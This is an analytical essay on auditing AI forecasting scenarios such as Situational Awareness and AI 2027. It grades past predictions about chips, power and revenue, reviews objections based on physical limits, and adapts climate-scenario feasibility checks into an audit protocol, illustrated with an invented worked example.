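### Two reviews of *Situational Awareness*

AI models produced much of two 2026 reviews of Aschenbrenner's essay. For the first, in March, a reviewer had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims against web evidence and Google's Gemini criticise the results. The reviewer supplied the prompts and framing, and Claude did the analysis. The second, a two-year scorecard also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), carries a notice that more than 30% of its text is probably AI-generated. Anthropic also earns some of the revenue that both reviews assess, so an auditor should check the figures against company accounts.

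The scorecard has three predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two that are too early to grade. The clearest success is the prediction about investment, which has exceeded the essay's projection. The prediction about the size of the largest cluster is also close. Aschenbrenner expected about 1 gigawatt in 2026, and the Abilene campus had 0.6 gigawatts running by April, out of a planned 1.2. The prediction marked wrong is that freely available models would fall far behind. In mid-2026 the best Chinese ones were about three to six months behind, though a commenter argued that the real gap was much larger.

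Both reviewers counted Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast as a miss. He had extended OpenAI's early growth to suggest that a large technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The highest figure in the March review was about $60 billion.

That verdict now looks too harsh. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July, so the prediction was almost exactly on time for the industry. It was too high for a single company, since Anthropic was at about $65 billion. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47%, it passed $100 billion in mid-November, about five months late. That is a small error for a two-year forecast that extended a trend from only two data points.

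### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The best evidence from outside the scenarios is a survey by the forecasting group AI Digest. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The organisers recruited respondents mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so this group would be expected to overestimate AI more than most.

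The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used August revenue for OpenAI. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, which would have given at most about $19 billion from the correct baseline. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

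Forecasts of test scores were much more accurate. The median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Forecasters expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, where the result was 80.9%, and 62% on a cybersecurity test, where it was 82%. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 forecast about as accurately as the rest, so good short-term forecasts are weak evidence that someone's long-term view is right.

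Some later revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Todd's prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by year-end now looks too high.

### The internet that ran on coal

Stories about computing have also been badly wrong about physical quantities. In "Dig more coal — the PCs are coming" (Forbes, May 1999), Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity. They estimated that all computing equipment used 13%, and thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's output within a decade. Investment banks and politicians repeated these figures, especially during California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001.

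Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate one type of equipment at a time. They replaced Mills's assumptions with measured power use and better counts of machines, and found that the total was about eight times too high. The internet used about 1% of US electricity. In a fuller study published in 2001, the laboratory estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2%, or 3% with telephone equipment and electronics manufacturing included.

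The mistake was in the conversion factors. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when a PC and monitor of the time drew about 150. They multiplied a realistic number of machines by the wrong wattage, which produced a total that looked like a measurement. Anyone could have found the error by testing a PC with a plug-in meter.

The forecast's growth rate was less extreme than its starting figure. Going from 13% to 50% of a slowly growing total in ten years takes growth of about 17% a year, which many new technologies have achieved, so a critic who checked only the growth rate might have accepted the forecast. Data centres still used only about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to the same laboratory.

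### Have physical quantities held up better?

The table collects the clearest results by type. The last column gives the best current estimate.

| Type | Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | AI 2027: AI chips made in 2025 | 11 million H100-equivalents | about 13 million |
| Physical | *Situational Awareness*: largest cluster in 2026 | about 1 gigawatt | 0.6 at Abilene in April |
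| Physical | *What 2026 Looks Like*: chip factories by 2024 | "lots of new fabs" | 3 suited to AI, none for the most advanced chips |
| Physical | Huber and Mills: internet's share of US electricity | 8% | about 1% |
| Money | AI 2027: spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | probably more |
| Money | AI 2027: leading company's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion |
| Money | AI 2027: leading company's revenue, end of 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion by the third quarter |
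| Money | *Situational Awareness*: one company's AI revenue, mid-2026 | $100 billion | about $65 billion |
| Money | 2025 survey: revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Capability | AI 2027: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Capability | 2025 survey: cybersecurity test | 62% | 82% |
| Capability | AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | September 2026 |
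| Politics | AI 2027: China centralises its AI companies by mid-2026 | yes | no |
| Opinion | 2025 survey: Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The recent physical forecasts were close, but they covered short periods. Chipmakers made the chips of 2025 in factories that existed when AI 2027 came out, and many of the data centres of 2026 were already under construction. In his 2021 story, Kokotajlo had to predict factories that companies had not yet decided to build, and he got them wrong. Physical quantities may therefore be easier to forecast mostly because long lead times make the next year or two unusually predictable.

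Some capability forecasts have been too early and others too late. The largest error was in mathematics, where the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was nearly three decades too late. No recent forecast of chips or power has been anywhere near that far off.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasts about politics and culture have done worse than technical ones. In a 2021 story, Kokotajlo overestimated AI propaganda and expected the internet to split along ideological lines. In AI 2027, China brings its AI companies together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek and its rivals are in fact still competing. These examples are convincing, though Nardo chose them and didn't count all the predictions of each type.

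The Hamburg tracker's compiler found the opposite pattern, with developments in security and government mostly coming earlier than predicted and those in computing and test scores falling behind. In the story, AI becomes able to find large numbers of unknown software flaws in early 2027, but about a year before that, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could do this. This gives the tracker some support on security, although finding software flaws is at least as much a technical ability as a political event. On computing, the chip-sales data support the AI Futures Project, which found it mostly on pace.

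Most of the quantities that make these scenarios remarkable are still untested. AI 2027's 100 million H100-equivalents are due in a year, the 100-gigawatt cluster in 2030, and AI 2040's 50% growth in 2032. Suppliers were already working on most of the amounts graded so far when forecasters predicted them, but nobody has yet ordered most of the equipment needed for the later ones.

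## Objections from physical limits that events overtook

Critics who argue that a scenario's power, chips or money can't arrive in time are also making forecasts, and an auditor should grade those forecasts as strictly as the scenario's. That requires a quantity and a deadline. Most objections include a quantity, but many are vague about the deadline, which makes them hard to prove wrong.

### Five-gigawatt campuses

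In September 2024 OpenAI asked the White House to support data centres that would each need 5 gigawatts. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, had heard that OpenAI wanted five to seven of them. "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer," he told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Energy Connects as *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout*. He added that it certainly could not be done soon enough to help national security.

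Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI reportedly wants to build 5-gigawatt data centers*, quotes a similar objection from Alex de Vries, who studies the energy use of computing: "How many grids have an entire Miami in spare capacity, all the time?" Grids keep spare capacity for peaks in demand, but data centres run continuously.

Two years later, nobody has opened a 5-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling. The largest site under construction should reach about 2.7 gigawatts in 2028. OpenAI's Ohio campus is supposed to start at 4.25 gigawatts, but its first capacity isn't due until 2028. The objection has held so far, but Dominguez gave no date, so it is unclear when it would count as wrong.

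OpenAI has partly avoided the problem by building smaller campuses. Its seven US Stargate sites should have more than 9 gigawatts in total, nearly as much as two of the campuses that Dominguez thought impossible. A company may also be able to use separate sites together. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists an October 2025 report describing a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. The objection therefore doesn't count against a scenario in which one company needs 5 gigawatts, unless the scenario needs all of it in one place.

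Dominguez also said that month that a multi-gigawatt data centre "could only be done at the location the power is produced", according to Energy Connects' *Constellation CEO Says US Should Copy China to Meet AI Power Use*. He was partly right. Epoch AI found that at least three of the Stargate sites will use their own gas plants, but the Wisconsin and Michigan sites, at 1.3 and 1.4 gigawatts and due in late 2028, are planned to rely on the grid.

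### A power shortage by 2027

In November 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that 40% of existing AI data centres would be "operationally constrained by power availability" by 2027, and that shortages would limit the growth of new ones from 2026. It expected demand to grow faster than utilities could expand, with AI servers needing 500 terawatt-hours in 2027. ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators* gives Gartner's figures for earlier years.

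Gartner (2026) has since published much lower estimates. The older figures may include cooling, so the last row of this table adds a share of cooling and other infrastructure in proportion to the servers' electricity use.

| Electricity for AI servers (terawatt-hours) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, November 2024 | 335 | 401 | 500 |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| June 2026, with a share of cooling | 147 | 267 | 395 |

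Even with cooling included, the first forecast for 2025 was more than double the actual figure, so part of the predicted shortage depended on demand that didn't exist. Gartner now expects AI servers' electricity use to grow by 84% in 2026, the year shortages were supposed to start limiting growth.

However, Gartner also says that power now constrains AI capacity, and many developers would agree. Its 40% figure is nearly impossible to check because there is no public count of "operationally constrained" data centres. A prediction of how many gigawatts would open late would have been much easier to check.

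### Chip parts and money

Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027 gives a more precise limit. Dean expected packaging and memory to hold the growth of AI silicon to about 1.65-fold a year through 2027. Judging by chip sales, output in H100-equivalents grew about 2.6-fold in 2025. Dean attributed 1.35-fold growth to better chips, which leaves about 1.9-fold growth in silicon, roughly 15% above the limit. Manufacturers passed it because TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity and AI companies took memory from other buyers. There is little more memory to take from those buyers, so Dean's limit may still hold in 2027.

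Objections about money have been less precise. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman wanted as much as $7 trillion for chips and power. Meyer recalls that people widely scoffed at the figure, and The New York Times reported that Altman later reduced it to hundreds of billions. OpenAI denies that it ever considered multitrillion-dollar projects. The scoffers were right about $7 trillion, which the four largest technology companies would need more than nine years to spend at their combined 2026 rate. But those companies now spend hundreds of billions a year, which would also have sounded extravagant in early 2024.

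In June 2024 David Cahn, of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, calculated that AI would need about $600 billion a year in revenue to justify the chips that companies were buying. Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic now pay about $140 billion a year, so the gap Cahn described was real, even allowing for other AI revenue. The gap didn't stop the spending, because the largest buyers had other profits and investors were willing to wait. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing, but two months earlier it had found that five large companies' capital spending was about to exceed their operating cash flow. Financing has not been a limit so far, but it could become one if investors lose patience.

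### How xAI got its power in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, shows how a developer can beat a normal lead time and how doing so can harm other people. According to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Musk has said that xAI was told a data centre could take up to two years to build from scratch. xAI has some reason to overstate that estimate, since it built faster. It considered eight locations, chose an empty Electrolux factory in Memphis, and finished Colossus 1 there in 122 days.

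The chips started running in July 2024, before the site had enough grid power, so xAI used temporary gas turbines. The county required no air permit because the turbines weren't permanent, as The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* explains. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Doug McGowen, the head of the city's utility, had warned that Memphis's infrastructure could handle only so much. Early that year, xAI applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines. About four months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site and found 35 turbines.

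The grid connection came on 1 May 2025. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced 150 megawatts from a new substation and another 150 megawatts of batteries for outages and peak hours. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported that the site then had 200,000 chips and that a second phase would bring its grid power to 300 megawatts.

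Colossus 2 needed far more power. In mid-2025 xAI bought a former power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the state let it run turbines there for up to 12 months without a permit, SemiAnalysis reported. The turbines burn gas in Mississippi and send the electricity to Tennessee. xAI installed 27 of them between August and December. State officials counted 46 in May 2026, 60 in June and 69 in July, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

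By November, Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, which would need roughly 1,320 megawatts with cooling. The July turbines exceeded that need by about a third, within the 30 to 70% of extra capacity the IEA considers necessary for reliable on-site gas. A developer waiting for new conventional turbines could not have supplied this much power so quickly.

People living nearby bore much of the burden. An acoustics firm found that low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, and residents have sued over lost sleep and falling property values. One resident's air monitors recorded fine-particle levels above the federal daily standard about a third of the time, though they couldn't show how much came from the turbines. The turbines also waste fuel, since a conventional plant that reuses its exhaust heat can be about 1.5 times as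 efficient.

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing in a complaint published by Earthjustice (2026) that xAI needed permits and pollution controls before it started. In May the NAACP estimated that 33 of the turbines could emit 2,508 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, ten times the limit for each of the Stargate developers' plants in New Mexico. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons.

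The federal government took xAI's side, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. The state has allowed 13 turbines to stay beyond their 12-month limit, and the newest may remain until July 2027 while xAI builds 41 permanent ones. But the court refused to dismiss the case, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 1 November 2026). The route might be closed to the next company, or even to xAI, so an auditor shouldn't assume that everyone can build this fast.

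### Demand forecasts went up

Forecasters raised their projections of how much electricity data centres would use. If power had become a tighter limit than they expected, they should have lowered those projections.

| Forecast | Data-centre use in 2030 (terawatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | 945 |
| IEA, April 2026 | 950 |
| IEA, November 2026 | about 1,000 |
| Gartner, November 2025 | 980 |
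| Gartner, June 2026 | over 1,200 |

The IEA's first figure is close to Japan's present electricity use (James, 2026, *The electricity the world's data centres swallow may roughly double by 2030*). The latest figure is about 6% higher, but it is rounded and comes from a differently defined scenario, so the real revision may be smaller.

The increase in Gartner's forecast is more striking, at 22% in seven months. Gartner (2025) started from almost the same consumption in 2025, so nearly all of the increase comes from faster expected growth, about 22% a year instead of 17%. Gartner still warns that the grid won't be able to supply all the data centres developers want, which is consistent with the higher forecast because a shortage can slow growth without stopping it.

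### Why these objections go wrong

Critics often treat the current supply as fixed. A 2024 forum post read aloud on the podcast The Nonlinear Library argued that power plants could limit US data centres, because the country might have to build plants about six times as fast. The writer noted that keeping old plants open would help. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes a Duke University study which found that US grids could connect roughly 100 gigawatts of new data centres without new power plants or lines, if the data centres used less power when demand on the grid was highest.

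Dominguez now makes a similar argument, telling investors in August 2026 that the system had significant spare capacity in more than 99% of hours. "We have a peak capacity concern, not an energy concern", Dominguez said, according to Utility Dive. The remaining hours total less than 88 a year, and batteries or on-site generators could cover them. That largely answers de Vries's question about Miami, though the spare capacity still has to be near the site.

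Critics also underestimate how much companies will pay to avoid a delay. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Bernstein estimates that electricity for a gigawatt costs about $1.3 billion a year. If a company paid twice that for on-site power, the extra cost would equal only six or seven weeks of revenue. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 of the chips in Memphis, so xAI had good reason to accept expensive power.

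Relying on average lead times causes a different error. Works in Progress reports that the median US power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. But a developer can look for the quickest site. If one site in ten could get power within two years, a company that considered eight independent sites, the number xAI considered, would have a 57% chance of finding at least one, and a company that considered 20 would have an 88% chance. The average matters more for a scenario's world total, because the whole industry can't use the few quickest sites.

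Finally, the input that runs out first can change, which a critic may overlook. In March 2025 CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing. A few months earlier, chip packaging capacity had been almost fully in use, and by the end of the year memory was the scarcest part of the chip supply. Epoch AI also changed its emphasis. In 2025 it expected companies to find enough chips and capital for the largest AI supercomputers but thought they might run short of power by 2030, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports. That December it argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

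Optimists can make the same mistake. If there is enough power for 50 gigawatts of new data centres, chip packaging for 45 and memory for 40, companies can build 40. Doubling the memory supply raises that to only 45, because packaging then runs out. An objection based on one limit can therefore prove wrong without the scenario becoming much more feasible.

### Objections that held

Objections that proved wrong are easier to remember than those that proved right. A data centre that opens in 122 days makes news around the world, while a 5-gigawatt campus that doesn't open gets less attention. Companies also tend to reduce an impossible plan before it fails, as Altman reportedly did with the $7 trillion. A list of famous wrong objections is therefore as biased as a list of famous wrong scenarios. The objections graded here aren't a random sample either, so we can't use them to estimate how often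 critics are right.

Several less dramatic warnings have held up. Memory makers have sold out, and the wait for a large gas turbine is about five years. Dominguez still thinks the United States is "very behind" China in building power supply, according to Semafor's *Constellation CEO says US not ‘going to win’ race with China* (2026). These shortages have slowed growth or made it more expensive, but they haven't stopped it.

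A correct warning can also look wrong later because people acted on it. If manufacturers hear that chip packaging will run short and build more factories, the shortage ends early. The critic may still have been right about what would have happened without the new factories.

### What makes an objection last

An objection based on a physical limit is hardest to overcome when the limited input has no good substitute, its supply takes years to expand, and it comes from a single supplier. The table applies these three tests to the main inputs.

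| Input | Substitutes | Time to expand | Suppliers | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | empty factories, tents | months to about three years | many | limit often passed |
| Packaging | few | about a year | mainly TSMC | limit passed in 2025 |
| Power for one site | on-site gas, batteries, other sites | months to several years | usually one local utility | passed at 1 gigawatt, not at 5 |
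| Large gas turbines | smaller or second-hand machines, fuel cells | about five years' wait | a few | partly holding |
| High-bandwidth memory | ordinary memory, much slower | two to three years | three | holding, probably through 2027 |
| EUV machines | older chips, less efficient | many years | ASML | probably not tested before 2028 |

Packaging has a dominant supplier and lacks substitutes, but TSMC could still nearly double its capacity in about a year, so those two conditions aren't enough to create a hard limit. EUV machines meet all three conditions, which makes them the hardest limit in the table.

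A shortage that takes three years to fix is a serious objection to a scenario set in 2027 but a weak one to a scenario set in 2035. To make a strong case, a critic has to show that the shortage can't be fixed before the scenario's date and that the remaining substitutes are too small to cover it.

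## How a systematic consistency check would work

A scenario needs its chips, power and money at the same time, so an auditor has to test them together. At least two research groups have done this for AI, and climate researchers have done it for more than a thousand scenarios.

### Testing several limits at once

In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, with a separate ceiling for each of four limits. One limit was latency, the unavoidable delay as data moves through the chips and the network during each training step.

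| Limit | Available for one training run in 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips.

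Its power estimate started from US data centres growing from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the leading company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one run, the run would get about 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimated the requirement by scaling up the 27 megawatts that Meta needed to train Llama 3.1. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but because of efficiency gains and longer training it would need only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. The requirement ratio was therefore about 0.75.

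The power and chip ceilings now look too low. The United States probably had about 21 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 and should pass 30 in 2026 or 2027, at least three years earlier than projected. Epoch AI calculated that for one company to have the 20 million H100-equivalents the run requires, the world would need about 100 million. Judging by chip sales, the world should have about 53 million by the end of 2026. Even if sales grew only 1.5-fold in 2027, the total would pass 100 million that year. But a company would still have to bring together 6 gigawatts for one run, and the largest single site has about 1.2. Sales and site records provide no basis for updating the data and latency ceilings.

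CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* tests financing, hardware and power. It considers three durations for the investment surge that followed ChatGPT: two years, like the dot-com boom; five, like the spread of the PC; or eight or more, like the Second Industrial Revolution. In the most aggressive case, spending reaches $2.35 trillion by 2030 and AI adds 83.7 gigawatts of demand to the US grid, about as much as the peak load of Texas.

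CSIS found that power was the tightest constraint. Money seemed manageable, because interest and depreciation on the data centres would reach $430 billion a year in 2030, compared with $7.3 trillion for the rest of US business. AI would also need 15 to 50% of TSMC's capacity.

The chip result is less reliable than it looks. CSIS's H100-equivalents get cheaper partly through better algorithms, but the TSMC capacity figure counts only hardware. The comparison therefore mixes two units and probably overstates AI's share. CSIS also cites an estimate that performance per dollar triples every two years, or a 42% annual fall in cost, but its model uses 48%. After six years at the model's rate, each dollar buys nearly twice as much computing as it would at the cited rate.

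Spending has grown faster than in CSIS's most aggressive case. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will have spent about $1.4 trillion from 2024 to 2026. Another $1 trillion in 2027 would take the total past what that case projects by 2030, although some of the money goes abroad or to other uses.

### How climate researchers test scenarios

In *A critical review of global decarbonization scenarios* (2015), Loftus, Cohen and colleagues checked 17 plans for cutting carbon emissions against the historical record. They calculated how fast each plan would build low-carbon power plants, relative to the size of the economy, and how fast it would reduce the energy needed per dollar of output.

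Most of the plans called for building power plants at roughly historical rates, but all of them needed unprecedented improvements in energy use. Three plans that excluded nuclear power and carbon capture were outliers. According to Grist, they required 5 to 23 gigawatts of new capacity a year for every trillion dollars of GDP, or 1.4 to 15 times the historical rate.

The result of a consistency check depends on the measure used. Van Sluisveld (2015), in *Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2 °C scenarios*, found that some rates of change become unprecedented before mid-century, but that measures adjusted for overall growth stay broadly within the historical range. AI spending also looks more extreme in dollars than as a share of national output. An auditor should therefore report both absolute and growth-adjusted measures.

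In *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021) replaced a single pass mark with graded thresholds. They rated 24 indicators of geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional limits as a low, medium or high concern in each decade. IIASA, the Austrian institute where several of the team work, describes a medium concern as a change that researchers could plausibly extrapolate from current knowledge, and a high concern as one that is unprecedented and speculative.

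| Change over ten years | Medium concern | High concern |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in wind's or solar's share of electricity | 10 percentage points | 20 points |
| Rise in nuclear power's share | 5 points | 10 points |
| Rise in the share of coal with carbon capture | 2 points | 5 points |
| GDP lost to climate policy | 5% | 10% |
| Fall in energy demand | 10% | 20% |

They applied the thresholds to 90 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C. Institutions raised the most concern, because many scenarios had emissions falling fast in regions whose governments probably couldn't manage it. Technology and changes in behaviour raised few concerns, but many scenarios left out the relevant figures on behaviour.

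Brutschin and colleagues combined the ratings with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. They chose it so that good scores would compensate less for bad ones. It has that effect when a high score is good, but here a high score means more concern. If the ratings count as 1, 2 and 3, one high concern and four low ones have an ordinary average of 1.4 but a geometric mean of only 1.25. For AI scenarios, any average would be misleading because spare chips can't make up for missing electricity, so the overall rating should be the worst individual rating.

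### When history is a poor guide

Thresholds based on history penalise real breaks with the past, such as Anthropic's recent revenue growth. Jewell and Cherp point out in *The feasibility of climate action* (2023) that early forecasts were wrong about both the growth of nuclear power and the cost of solar panels. Brutschin and colleagues acknowledge that the "feasibility frontier might quickly shift".

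Current criteria for climate scenarios partly solve this by treating past and future years differently. The IAM Consortium, an association of climate-economy modelling groups, fails a scenario only for contradicting data from past years. For problems in later years, it records a medium or high concern instead.

It also sets near-term thresholds from project lists and market forecasts, and these are looser for technologies that are quick to build. Nuclear capacity in 2030 raises a medium concern if it is more than 5% above existing plants plus three-quarters of those under construction. Solar capacity raises a high concern only if it exceeds existing capacity by more than 10% plus 2.2 times the additions in a market forecast.

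Riahi, Clarke and colleagues applied similar criteria to 1,595 scenarios in *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*. Only 347 passed the comparison with past data, and 162 remained after the checks on feasibility and sustainability. Many scenarios failed because they were old. Of the 1,538 that included a figure for coal use in 2025, 966 had one more than 25% above or below the actual level.

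Riahi and colleagues also set lower limits, and 315 scenarios had implausibly little wind power in 2030. Audits of AI scenarios need lower limits too. A scenario with 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in 2027 is wrong, because manufacturers had already sold more than that by the end of 2025.

### A protocol

An audit of an AI scenario could combine these methods in eight steps:

1. Extract every dated claim and record which version of the text it comes from.
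2. Derive the quantities each claim implies, with the conversion factors and their sources. Mark anything the story leaves too vague to calculate as "not stated", which is different from a pass.
3. Check the accounting identities for stocks, power, spending and AI copies.
4. Compare each requirement with what suppliers could deliver by the date, both normally and with exceptional effort.
5. Compare required growth rates with the fastest on record for something of similar size.
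6. List the escapes, which are the developments in the story that could remove a shortage, such as better algorithms, emergency powers or factories that AI manages. Each needs a size and a date.
7. Write down what evidence would change each verdict.
8. Publish the audit before the scenario's dates, and have somebody else grade both the scenario and the audit afterwards.

To allow for exceptional effort in step 4, an auditor can follow the IPCC's *The feasibility of mitigation scenarios*, which sets a separate, higher "best-case" threshold for major political support or a technological breakthrough. A scenario that fits only within this threshold depends on such support or a breakthrough, so the auditor should check whether the story includes it.

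In step 7, auditors write down what evidence would change their verdict, which makes them less likely to explain that evidence away later. For example, an auditor who rejects a data centre for lack of power might write that signed turbine orders by a certain month would reverse the verdict.

### How error limits the verdict

A requirement ratio usually comes from multiplying and dividing several uncertain numbers, such as watts per chip, chips per wafer and one company's share of supply. Suppose there are n of them, and each has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor f of the truth. If their errors are independent, some will cancel, and the combined error factor is

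E = exp(√n × ln f)

If a ratio depends on five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the combined uncertainty factor E is about 2.5. A ratio of 2 then has a likely range of 0.8 to 5, which is too low to justify rejecting a scenario. A ratio of 10 has a likely range of 4 to 25, which is high enough to reject one.

The errors are often correlated, because one mistaken industry report can push several numbers in the same direction. If each pair has correlation ρ, √n becomes √(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). The table shows the effect for five numbers, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

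| Correlation | Combined error factor | Chance that a ratio of 2 is really below 1 | The same for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 22% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 33% | 7% |
| 1 | 7.6 | 37% | 13% |

If the errors are strongly correlated, even a ratio of 10 isn't conclusive, and the auditor should look for a separate source for the most important number.

If an auditor uses the same watts-per-chip figure to calculate both the power a scenario needs and the power suppliers could provide, an error in that figure cancels out. The error doesn't cancel if the two calculations define a gigawatt differently.

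Published ranges can be wider than the one in this example. The top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for power was 22 times the bottom, an error factor of almost 5 in each direction. The 100-gigawatt cluster in *Situational Awareness* was 12.5 times Epoch's central estimate of 8 gigawatts, and still 2.2 times the top of its range.

### An invented example

Here is a short story about an imaginary company:

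> In January 2030 Northgate runs 5 million AI workers on 5 million chips. It starts building a single desert campus, and by December the campus holds another 20 million chips, giving Northgate half of the world's 40 million. Better software lets its chips run 100 million workers, each more skilled than before. Revenue triples in 2030. By December 2031, Northgate's factories make a million robots a month.

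The supply figures are invented too. Northgate could buy 10 million chips in 2030 and raise $400 billion. Each chip needs a kilowatt, a gigawatt of data centres costs $40 billion, and one site can get 2 gigawatts within a year. Software for workers of rising skill improves 2.5-fold a year. No company of Northgate's size has more than doubled its revenue in a year, and robot makers could reach a million robots a year by the end of 2031.

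The scored sheet gives each uncertain number an error factor of 1.5. It rejects a claim when the ratio exceeds the square of the combined error factor, which leaves roughly a 2% chance that the claim is feasible.

| Claim | Needed | Available | Ratio | Uncertain numbers | Reject above | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the world's chips | 20 million | 25 million in the story | | 0 | | internal contradiction |
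| New chips in 2030 | 20 million | 10 million | 2 | 2 | 3 | doubtful |
| One campus | 20 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts | 10 | 2 | 3 | beyond capacity |
| Cost of the campus | $800 billion | $400 billion | 2 | 3 | 4 | doubtful |
| Four workers per chip | 4-fold gain | 2.5-fold gain | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | doubtful |
| Revenue growth | 3-fold | 2-fold record | 1.5 | | | beyond precedent |
| Robots | 12 million a year | 1 million a year | 12 | 5 | 6 | beyond capacity |

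The contradiction is probably a slip, since 25 million is five-eighths of 40 million and the plot doesn't depend on the exact share. The campus is a more serious error, but the story could still work if Northgate built ten smaller ones. The robot count is a failure of the plot, because the story doesn't explain how factories could make 12 times as many robots as the auditor thinks possible.

None of the three doubtful claims is enough on its own to reject the story, but the story needs all three to be true. An auditor who looked only at individual lines would miss how unlikely that is. Separately, the claims have about an 11%, 16% and 12% chance of being feasible. If the errors were independent, the chance that all three are feasible would be about 0.2%. With correlated errors it would be higher, though never above 11%.

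The rest of the sheet records the escapes and the evidence that would change each verdict.

| Claim | Possible escape | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Northgate outbids its rivals | signed orders for 20 million chips |
| One campus | ten separate sites | permits and power equipment for all ten by early 2030 |
| Cost | suppliers lend the money | a signed loan of about $400 billion |
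| Four workers per chip | better software | tests showing more skilled work on a quarter of the computing |
| Robots | none in the story | gear makers already expanding tenfold in 2030 |

### Who should do the audits

Scenario writers know their own assumptions best, so they should publish the quantities and conversion factors behind a story, but they shouldn't be the only people who judge those numbers. Jewell and Cherp warn that scientists who develop climate scenarios with policymakers may avoid rigorous checks, which could show that a political goal is infeasible. AI scenario writers face similar pressure if they advise governments or want the public to support a plan. Critics also have their own interests, as do companies that sell forecasts.

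The collection of climate scenarios is a reasonable template. Modelling groups submit scenarios, which are all assessed against the same published criteria, and those criteria went through open external review. *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025* (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual update by researchers from several institutes.

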